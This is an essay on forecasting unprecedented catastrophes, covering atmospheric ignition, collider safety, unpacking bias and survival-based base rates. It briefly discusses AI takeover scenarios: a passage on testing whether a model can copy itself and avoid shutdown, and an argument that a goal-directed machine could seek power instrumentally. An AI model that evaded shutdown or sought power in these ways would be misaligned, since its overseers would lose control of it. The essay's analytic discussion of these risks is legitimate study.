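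Jonas's rule was "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because the stakes are enormous and our ability to predict is poor. Whether this is a good rule for choosing which forecasts to act on depends on how people should decide under uncertainty. It doesn't imply that the gloomier forecast is more often right, and Jonas conceded that knowing what is possible is "certainly insufficient for cogent prediction".

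Jonas also pointed out that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*), so it would be unjust to mock the prophet when the disaster doesn't happen. This is a problem for anyone who scores forecasts, because no disaster follows whether the warning worked or was groundless, and so every false prophet can use Jonas's defence.

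The sociologist Lee Clarke argues for more attention to consequences. *Worst Cases* (Clarke, 2005) contrasts "probabilistic" thinking, which treats worry about unlikely events as irrational, with thinking about what would happen if they occurred. A later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, argues that large disasters are too few to show how often disasters of each size occur, so people need a second way of reasoning about them, with its own tools to keep it disciplined. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says "We can use possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking" and gives the example of air passengers who know that crashes are very rare and also know what would happen to them in one.

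Clarke's examples support a weaker conclusion than the one needed here, because none of them involves an unprecedented accident. Airlines and life insurers have excellent records of how often people die. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate, and the authorities could have caught the planners. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was by Clarke's account "predictable and predicted", so officials failed to act on a scenario that others had already imagined.

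Clarke's practical advice may be more useful. He recommends giving supplies and authority to local communities, because the people nearby are the first to respond to any emergency. This preparation helps even when nobody foresaw the disaster, as long as some people survive it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists imagined a way it could cause a global catastrophe. Atomic nuclei that collide at very high temperatures can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air enough to make more of them fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, worried about this, but several colleagues gave persuasive reasons why it couldn't happen. By the day of the test the idea had become a joke,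 and Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

In 1946 three of the project's physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, wrote up a calculation that was probably similar to the wartime ones. Fusion would heat the air, but hot electrons would give off radiation, which would escape because air is transparent to it. The physicists compared the rates of heating and energy loss, because the reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it.

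Where the physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose a value to exaggerate the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than anyone had reason to expect, and that all the energy would stay where it was released. They also checked other reactions, including those of hydrogen in the steam that an explosion might raise from the ocean. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They concluded in the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

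The safety margin became uncomfortably small at the highest temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have reached them. Konopinski and his colleagues still recommended further work, because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory strengthened the conclusion by calculating that even igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, and twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

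Bostrom nevertheless calls Trinity the first man-made existential risk. On his view, risk depends on what people know at the time, so the risk existed until someone had ruled the disaster out. Whether or not one accepts that definition, the physicists were right to investigate. It took them a little time and gave them no reason to cancel the test. But the disaster they had imagined was physically impossible, so intelligent people taking a scenario seriously is only weak evidence that it could happen.

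People can also fail to imagine a danger. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted he knew little about nuclei, but warned that nobody, however clever, can foresee everything that could go wrong in an experiment unlike any before it.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, a bomb did surprise its designers. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear device that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

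Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, trace the error to lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. The designers were among the best physicists in the world, and they knew that a mistake could be deadly. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy.

Castle Bravo is a reason to trust the ignition calculation less. Experts at the same laboratory did both calculations, in the same branch of physics, and the one for Castle Bravo was badly wrong because the bomb's designers overlooked a reaction. The 1946 physicists were more careful, since they wanted an upper limit on the danger rather than a best guess. But exaggerating every reaction they considered could not protect against one they had missed. They looked for missing reactions and found nothing important.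 Still, an outsider reading both calculations beforehand would have found it hard to tell which to trust.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use such errors to explain why very small calculated risks are misleading. When scientists calculate the chance of a disaster, they are really giving the chance of a disaster *if their argument is sound*. Someone who has to decide whether to go ahead needs the total risk, which is

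P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the disaster would happen if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

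The table keeps those two assumptions and changes the figure in the report.

| Risk according to the report | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Correcting for the chance that an argument is mistaken hardly changes estimates of ordinary risks. Below about one in a million, however, the reader learns almost nothing more from a smaller figure, and even a proof that the disaster is impossible still leaves a risk of about one in a million. The correction also lowers the estimate when an argument makes a disaster almost certain, since that argument may be mistaken too.

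Judging by error rates in other fields, one in a thousand seems a reasonable guess for how often serious flaws occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all faced the scrutiny that the top journals do. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists writing a safety report may be more careful, but they would have to be thousands of times more reliable for readers to take a figure of one in a billion at face value.

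The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed matters just as much and is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Even if Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made a mistake in their algebra, the air would not have burned. Someone who puts the chance of disaster after a flaw at one in a billion, instead of one in a thousand, will get a total of about one in a billion and can accept the report's figure. People can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about the total, because the formula can't tell them which estimate of this chance is right.

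In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for the possibility that their model is wrong. They point out that the result must then be a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is mistaken. They are right, but a report's figure of one in a billion also includes a guess that the chance of a relevant mistake is negligible.

Applying the formula to the XPT would be more questionable, because a careful forecaster's overall probability should already allow for flawed reasoning. Still, superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and it is fair to ask how much a forecaster who gives that number has allowed for error.

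### Collider safety reviews

The most detailed attempts to calculate the risk of an imagined catastrophe concern particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, critics worried that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

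Physicists answered mainly by pointing to cosmic rays, natural particles that have been colliding with the Moon, stars and each other for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars should be exploding far more often than they do. An influential 1999 analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

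Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did notice a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only live on a planet that has survived and would find themselves on one even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

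As Ord and colleagues say, this proves that experts can overlook a significant flaw in a safety argument. But the repaired argument limited the risk to a lower level than the original 1999 analysis had. The episode is therefore evidence both that flaws are fairly common and that finding one needn't make a disaster more likely, and these have opposite effects on the total risk.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made black holes that got trapped inside the Earth without destroying it. And if they could last and lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made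 by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Using several layers of argument is the best answer to the formula. If three arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail only one time in a billion. Real arguments rely on some of the same physics, so the chance that all three fail must be higher than that, but it should still be well below one in a thousand.

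Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of a chance below 10^−40. No human argument can justify that much confidence. If there were a one in a trillion chance that the argument contained a relevant mistake, and a one in a billion chance of disaster given that mistake, the risk from this alone would be 10^−21, which is 10^19 times larger than 10^−40. Their paper's wording, "no risk of any significance", is easier to defend.

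Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed further review. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so to keep expected deaths below 1,000, the total risk had to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be under 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a number that low. Someone impressed by the three layered safety arguments could reasonably disagree, since there would be no danger unless all three failed.

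The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without causing a catastrophe. That does little to settle whether it could cause one, because even if the yearly risk were one in a million, there would almost certainly have been no catastrophe by now.

### Anyone can invent a disaster

If every imagined catastrophe deserved attention, people could demand attention for anything they could imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would respond if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. A sensible reader would ask for evidence, and governments are right to spend little time on alien invasions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may come too late, but governments still have to choose which speculative risks to spend money on.

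The formula seems to make this worse. Suppose a critic claims that a new kind of radio mast could end the world, and engineers show that it can't. The critic replies that the engineers may have made a mistake, and that even a tiny chance of one is too much with eight billion lives at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* discusses this problem, known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imaginary disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. One of the paper's replies is that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a weak defence, because the two sides disagree about the size of those probabilities, and anyone can avoid the charge by claiming a larger one.

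Ord and colleagues give a better answer in response to the objection that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Since there is no known way for a pencil to do this, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. A danger needs a mechanism, a chain of causes that makes disaster more likely if people go ahead than if they don't. This requirement rules out the pencil as a danger, and the radio mast too unless the critic can explain how it would kill anyone.

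A plausible mechanism is usually easy to invent, so the next step is to calculate whether the disaster could happen. Someone has to identify the quantities it depends on and check whether they are anywhere near the necessary values. Atmospheric ignition had a clear mechanism, but the calculation showed that the necessary values would not be reached. Independent experts should redo the calculation from scratch, because they are then less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.

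A safe test is better still, if one exists. Cosmic rays had already produced collisions similar to the collider's, at no risk to anyone. Where there is no such natural test, Ord and colleagues suggest using the same theory to predict smaller, more common accidents and checking whether they happen as often as it implies. The mousepox accident was an unplanned test of this kind.

These requirements work well in physics and much less well elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the risk from asteroids can be calculated because asteroids are purely physical and astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies respond, which no equation covers. The usual scenarios do describe a mechanism, in which people build a system more capable than themselves and lose control of it. Researchers can test parts of it,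 such as whether a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they can't calculate the rest.

A clear mechanism is a reasonable basis for investigating a scenario, which usually costs little, but restricting a technology or quoting a probability should require more evidence. Rejecting every scenario that lacks a calculation would mean ignoring any danger that science doesn't yet understand, including some of those for which imagination is most needed. A mechanism alone isn't enough to accept a scenario, though, because far too many scenarios have one.

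Investigating and forecasting also call for different abilities. It took nuclear physicists both to think of igniting the atmosphere and to show that it wouldn't happen. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which helps them judge a scenario but isn't an obvious way to come up with one. Their low estimates in the XPT are therefore no reason to stop looking for new dangers. Discovering a new danger also doesn't show that an expert is good at judging how likely it is.

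## Does imagining catastrophes make them seem too likely?

People have to imagine an unprecedented accident before they can guard against it, but imagining it in detail may make it seem more likely than it is. Tetlock tested this on some of the experts in *Expert Political Judgment*, using a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and write a full story of how each one could happen.

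### Canada and Japan

Tetlock asked the experts about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. They first estimated the probabilities of a few basic outcomes. Tetlock then divided these into many more specific scenarios and asked for the probability of each. Collins writes that the Canadian scenarios combined election results for separatist parties, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%.

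The probabilities the experts first gave added up to 100%. Those they gave for the detailed Canadian scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the open-minded foxes. Caplan, discussing the same chapter in *Mind Wide Open*, adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Specialists know enough to make each story convincing, and foxes take each one seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the stories that didn't fit their theory, which protected them in this case.

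In a passage that Caplan quotes, Tetlock describes an expert imagining that Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces align with Ontario and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. As the stories become more vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus", including the undramatic one in which Canadians keep arguing and the country stays together.

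Foxes did better than hedgehogs on ordinary questions because they considered several points of view. Considering many more during the exercise made them lose their lead. Many people who estimate extinction risks have similarly spent years imagining how a disaster could happen. Tetlock's result is a reason to suspect that their estimates are too high, especially those of open-minded specialists, whom one would otherwise trust most.

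The totals are better evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The experts' detailed forecasts scored badly partly because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. One of those events, Quebec's independence, nearly did, as voters rejected it by about one percentage point in 1995. With only two topics, a slightly different vote could have made the exercise look much better.

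### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

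P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* means splitting a general possibility into specific ones. Together, the specific descriptions usually have more support than the general one, so the judged probability rises. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map becomes more detailed. They explain the rise in two ways: a list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it can draw more attention to those they had already considered.

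The table shows how this could affect an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe this century. The amounts of support are invented.

| What the forecaster compares | Support for a catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| "AI, a pandemic, nuclear war or something else" and "no catastrophe" | 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.5 | 19 | 12% |
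| The same list and a list of ways in which people might prevent each disaster | 2.5 | 38 | 6% |

The estimate more than doubles between the first row and the second, although the forecaster learns nothing new about the world. It falls again in the third row because unpacking the alternative lowers it. An author can therefore raise or lower readers' estimates by choosing which outcome to describe in detail.

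Redelmeier and colleagues found the effect in doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164% rather than 100%. All four averages were also higher than the figures in the medical literature, so the specific descriptions had made the doctors less accurate as well as inconsistent.

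The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay when asked about survival, and the same patient a 21% chance of dying there when asked about death, for a total of 99%. People therefore neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever they are asked about. By this reasoning, a question about extinction caused by AI is more open to distortion than a question about whether humanity will survive, because the first lumps every other future together.

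The XPT's results show no obvious sign that imagining catastrophes makes them seem too likely. Superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war and the other named causes add up to only about half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. But the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and the same people answered both kinds of question, so thinking about the separate causes may have raised their estimates of the total too.

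Long lists of scenarios can also inflate the overall estimate of anyone who is reluctant to use very small numbers. A forecaster who gives each of 50 independent scenarios a 1% chance is committed to a 39% chance that at least one of them happens. Splitting one scenario into the steps it requires can instead make the estimate too low. If a disaster requires ten steps, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the disaster is only 35%. A sceptic who keeps adding steps, and never gives any of them more than 90%, can make almost anything look unlikely.

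### What people miss when a cause is left out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gives forecasters a reason to imagine more, although the evidence so far suggests they should imagine less. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. The one in this study showed why a car might not start, with six main causes, such as a flat battery or an ignition fault, and a seventh category for all other problems.

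*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same three psychologists (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment in more detail. They asked college students to divide every 100 failures among the causes on the diagram. Some students saw the full diagram, and others saw a version with three of the six causes missing. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they would have put all the failures from the missing causes under "all other problems", but they put only a few of them there. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did the same task.

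| Who saw which tree | "Other problems" on the full tree | What it should have been on the shortened tree | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

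In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This result matters most for extinction, because someone who estimates the total risk from a list of known dangers will probably give too little weight to unknown ones and so underestimate it.

Experts make such omissions too. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The systems were meant to be independent, but their electrical cables weren't kept apart, and one fire damaged all five.

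*Fault Trees* also contains evidence of unpacking. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one cause into two branches, people attributed more of the failures to it. But adding detail within the branches made little difference, so extra detail doesn't always inflate an estimate.

Imagining more causes therefore corrects omissions and inflates totals, often at the same time. If a forecaster reads a list of dangers and raises an estimate from 5% to 12%, the increase alone doesn't show how much of it is a correction. That depends partly on whether the list included dangers the forecaster hadn't considered. Learning about engineered pandemics for the first time is a good reason to raise the total, but reading a vivid account of how one might begin is not, if the forecaster had already allowed for them.

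### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader case against collecting doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and a newspaper essay adapted from it. Pinker argues that people judge small probabilities by imagining scenarios. They may think two scenarios are equally likely if both are equally easy to imagine, and the more disasters they can imagine, the more likely they think a disaster is. Pinker adds that commentators make the problem worse because audiences take people who predict doom more seriously than people who stay calm.

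There is good evidence that ordinary people misjudge risks in roughly this way. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. In figures Slovic and colleagues later published, the typical estimate was 564 for tornadoes, which killed about 99, and 1,476 for diabetes, which killed almost 39,000. Vividness was only part of the reason, because people tended to overestimate all small numbers of deaths and underestimate large ones. For example, they guessed about 100 deaths from vitamin poisoning, which hardly ever makes the news and killed about one person a year.

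Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms told the public that their work might conceivably create a dangerous microbe. People praised them at first, but the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people in the debate soon forgot that the danger was hypothetical.

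Émile Torres, who has written several books about existential risk, replied to Pinker's chapter almost line by line. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres points out that Pinker gives no evidence that these biases inflate the estimates of people who study extinction. Pinker's footnote at that point cites pages on terrorism statistics that mention neither of the biases he names. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who also writes on existential risk, endorses Torres's critique in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019).

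Torres is right about the footnote, but Pinker could have cited Tetlock's foxes and the doctors in Tel Aviv, who were all experts. Torres also says that scholars of existential risk know about these biases, which gives them some protection. That knowledge may help a little, but the foxes were the experts most inclined to doubt their own judgement, and Tetlock's exercise affected them most. A better reply is that experts don't always exaggerate the dangers they study. The nuclear specialists of 1988 and 1997 overestimated proliferation less than the generalists did.

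Torres adds that other biases make catastrophes seem too *unlikely*. People can observe only a history in which humanity survived, and they tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible disasters will happen. Even judging risks by what comes easily to mind can have this effect. Slovic and colleagues cite research on people living on flood plains, who treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about and couldn't picture a worse one. People can easily imagine a robot uprising because of films, but they have no memory of a human extinction to draw on. Neither Pinker nor Torres shows which group of biases is stronger.

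Torres is less convincing in citing an informal survey by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Pinker argues that such estimates are inflated, so citing one doesn't answer him. Median forecasts in the later XPT were much lower.

Pinker's other arguments are about the harm that warnings can do, and would matter even if the estimates were accurate.

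Pinker blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist, and notes that the American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons. Both examples show how much harm a false alarm can do, but both were about an enemy's weapons, and governments responded by arming or attacking. A mistaken warning about an asteroid would waste some money on telescopes. Pinker's point is strongest for dangers that give one country a reason to fear or race against another.

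Pinker worries that adding exotic dangers to the list will make climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. This is plausible, since money and attention are limited, but he gives no evidence in the essay that it happens. He also assumes we can tell which dangers are exotic. Häggström notes that in 2011 Pinker included a civilisation-ending nuclear war among the things people no longer had to worry about. By 2018 Pinker was calling nuclear war a real threat and nowhere near solved.

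Pinker's treatment of AI has the same weakness. The essay compares the fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K computer scare. A year later, *Enlightenment Wars* (Pinker, 2019) called AI that displaces humans "a sci-fi fantasy" and reported that many experts thought deep learning, the leading method, had stalled. In 2026, AI systems based on deep learning solved a Millennium Problem. That doesn't refute Pinker's separate argument that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. Häggström answers that argument with a theory that distinguishes a machine's final goals from the means it uses to reach them. On this theory, a machine with no desire for power could still seek it, because power is useful for almost any goal.

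Pinker argues that warnings of catastrophe can make people fatalistic, and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that the world's future looked so grim that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. Torres answers that fear can also motivate people, and offers personal experience as an example. The survey doesn't show that warnings made anyone give up, because selfish or gloomy people may be more inclined to expect a collapse, and one person's experience doesn't settle the matter either.

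The argument about imagination has the best evidence of all these arguments. It is a reason to be wary of estimates that people reach by listing scenarios, but not a reason to assume that an unfamiliar danger is imaginary.

### Can forecasters correct for it?

Tetlock tried to correct the probabilities by making them add up to 100% at the end of the scenario exercise, but the foxes didn't return to their original answers, and their adjusted forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

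The correction can fail. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that a country will stay united and a 20% chance that it will break up. The expert then considers four ways it could break up and gives each a 15% chance. With the 80% for unity, the total is now 140%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a 57% chance of unity and a 43% chance of a break-up. The numbers are consistent again, but the chance of a break-up has more than doubled.

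Redelmeier and colleagues found the same problem in doctors who had been told that their answers had to add up to 100%. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for two named illnesses and "none of the above", and put the last category at 50%. The other group's list named three more illnesses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Adding the three names also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis, one of the original two illnesses, from 31% to 16%.

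They suggest describing all the possibilities in similar detail. This is easy enough with a list of illnesses but harder with catastrophes, because there is no natural way to decide how many survival scenarios should balance five extinction scenarios.

Some training does seem to help. The Good Judgment Project taught some of its volunteers to work through scenarios, including best and worst cases, while making sure that their probabilities added up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says there is generally weak evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, but calls the project's training a rare exception. The volunteers learned several techniques at once, however, so the results don't show how much the 100% rule contributed.

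Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may also help. Tversky and Koehler found that when people estimated how often something happens, the sum of their estimates for the parts exceeded their estimate for the whole by less. But people can still neglect causes missing from a list. The students in the car experiment did so even though they were estimating how many failures out of 100 had each cause.

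A more promising approach is to estimate the probability from a base rate before imagining any scenarios, and then to give a reason for every departure from that estimate. Tetlock's foxes would have done better if they had kept their first answers. The Good Judgment Project's training, which included looking for a base rate, also improved accuracy, but on questions with many similar past cases. Past rates of change were a poor guide to AI progress, and superforecasters who started from them were too slow to expect new abilities.

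Organisers could also have one group invent the scenarios and another judge them. The judges would have less reason to defend a scenario they hadn't spent months on. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and the doctors' answers suggest it would solve only part of the problem. The doctors hadn't invented the outcomes they were judging, but reading a short description of one was enough to inflate the probability they gave it. The judges would at least need to see the competing possibilities alongside each scenario.

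Tournament organisers could measure the effect by copying the doctors' experiment. They would ask a random half of the forecasters for the chance of extinction from any cause, and give the other half a detailed list of causes before asking the same question. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the list had changed the estimate, but not which answer was closer to the truth.

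## What can base rates say about events that have never happened?

Forecasters who start from a base rate are less likely to be swayed by a vivid scenario. But human extinction has never happened, so there seem to be no cases to count. People who think the usual estimates are too high point to humanity's long record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has survived ice ages, giant volcanic eruptions, plagues and world wars, and everyone who predicted the end of the world has been wrong.

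If every century had carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all 3,000 centuries of human existence so far would have been less than one in ten trillion. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. Even the lower figure implies that this century is far more dangerous than the average one before it. That may be true, but believing it requires strong evidence about what has changed, not just a plausible story, since people could have told one in any century.

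### What a record without events implies

Suppose an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year. The chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which for small *f* is almost exactly e^(−*fn*). A common upper bound is the value of *f* at which such a long quiet spell would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*fn*) equal to 0.05 gives *fn* = 3.0, so

95% upper bound ≈ 3/*n* a year

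Humanity has survived for 300,000 years, which puts an upper bound on extinction risk of one in 100,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century, and so rules out a high risk. No nuclear weapon has been used in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, but those 81 years give an upper bound of 3.7% a year. At that rate, at least one use in the next century would be about 97% likely, so the record rules out almost no level of risk.

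An upper bound isn't an estimate. To get an estimate, a forecaster also needs a *prior*, meaning a probability for each possible value of *f* before looking at the record. The simplest prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* quiet years, the probability of each value is proportional to (1 − *f*)^*n*, and averaging over all of them puts the chance of *m* more quiet years at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is therefore

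P = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For extinction in the next century this is 100/300,101, or about 0.03%. For nuclear use it is 100/182, or 55%.

The second figure depends heavily on the prior, which assigns the same probability to a yearly chance of 90–91% as to one of 0–1%. The table shows the results for two other priors. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives extra weight to values near 0 and near 1. The last prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude between one in a million and one in ten.

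| Prior for the yearly chance | Extinction in the next century, after 300,000 quiet years | Nuclear use in the next century, after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 0.033% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.017% | 33% |
| All orders of magnitude equally likely | 0.027% | 9% |

The extinction figures differ by a factor of two and the nuclear figures by a factor of six. A prior with more weight on tiny chances would lower both columns. But no reasonable prior could raise the extinction figure much, because 300,000 years of survival would be very unlikely if the risk were constant and high. The nuclear record covers only 81 years, so the nuclear estimates depend largely on the prior.

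The choice of starting date also changes the estimate. Counting from just after Nagasaki leaves out the only war in which nuclear weapons were used. If the record includes 1945, it has one year with nuclear use out of 82, and the first prior gives an 80% chance of nuclear use in the next century instead of 55%.

The formula also ignores how bad the event is. Since Nagasaki, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, nobody has fired a thousand of them, and no nuclear war has killed everyone. All three records are 81 years long, so the first prior gives each event a 55% chance in the next century. That can't be right, because most uses of a nuclear weapon wouldn't lead to extinction. A forecaster has to choose a different prior for each event, using what people know about weapons, governments and survival. With a technology that doesn't exist yet, *n* is zero, and the formula gives a 100/101,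 or 99%, chance that humanity dies out in the technology's first century. This estimate comes entirely from the prior and isn't credible.

Engineers face the same problem with machines that have never failed. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses one of their formulas, 1/(3*n*), and gets about 0.4% a year when *n* is the 77 years of nuclear weapons. The first prior gives roughly three times that for a single year from the same data.

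Near misses could add information to a short record. Woo (2021) points out that analysts usually treat history as fixed, although chance could have turned many near misses into disasters. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A forecaster who accepts that estimate will think 81 years without nuclear war were partly luck. But someone has to judge how close each near miss came to disaster, and the people who gave low probabilities of nuclear war in 1997 also saw fewer close calls in the Cold War.

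### How likely is extinction from natural causes?

The argument from survival works best for dangers that have been around as long as humans have. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined. They didn't have to list the causes, so they avoided the mistake that students and mechanics made with the shortened fault tree. Their limit includes the risk from any unknown natural process that has threatened humans all along.

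One analysis used a baseline extinction rate of one in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived until now. It then calculated how high the rate would have to be to make survival ten times or a million times less likely than at the baseline. The answers depend on when the record of survival starts.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate that makes survival 10 times less likely | Rate that makes it a million times less likely |
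|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
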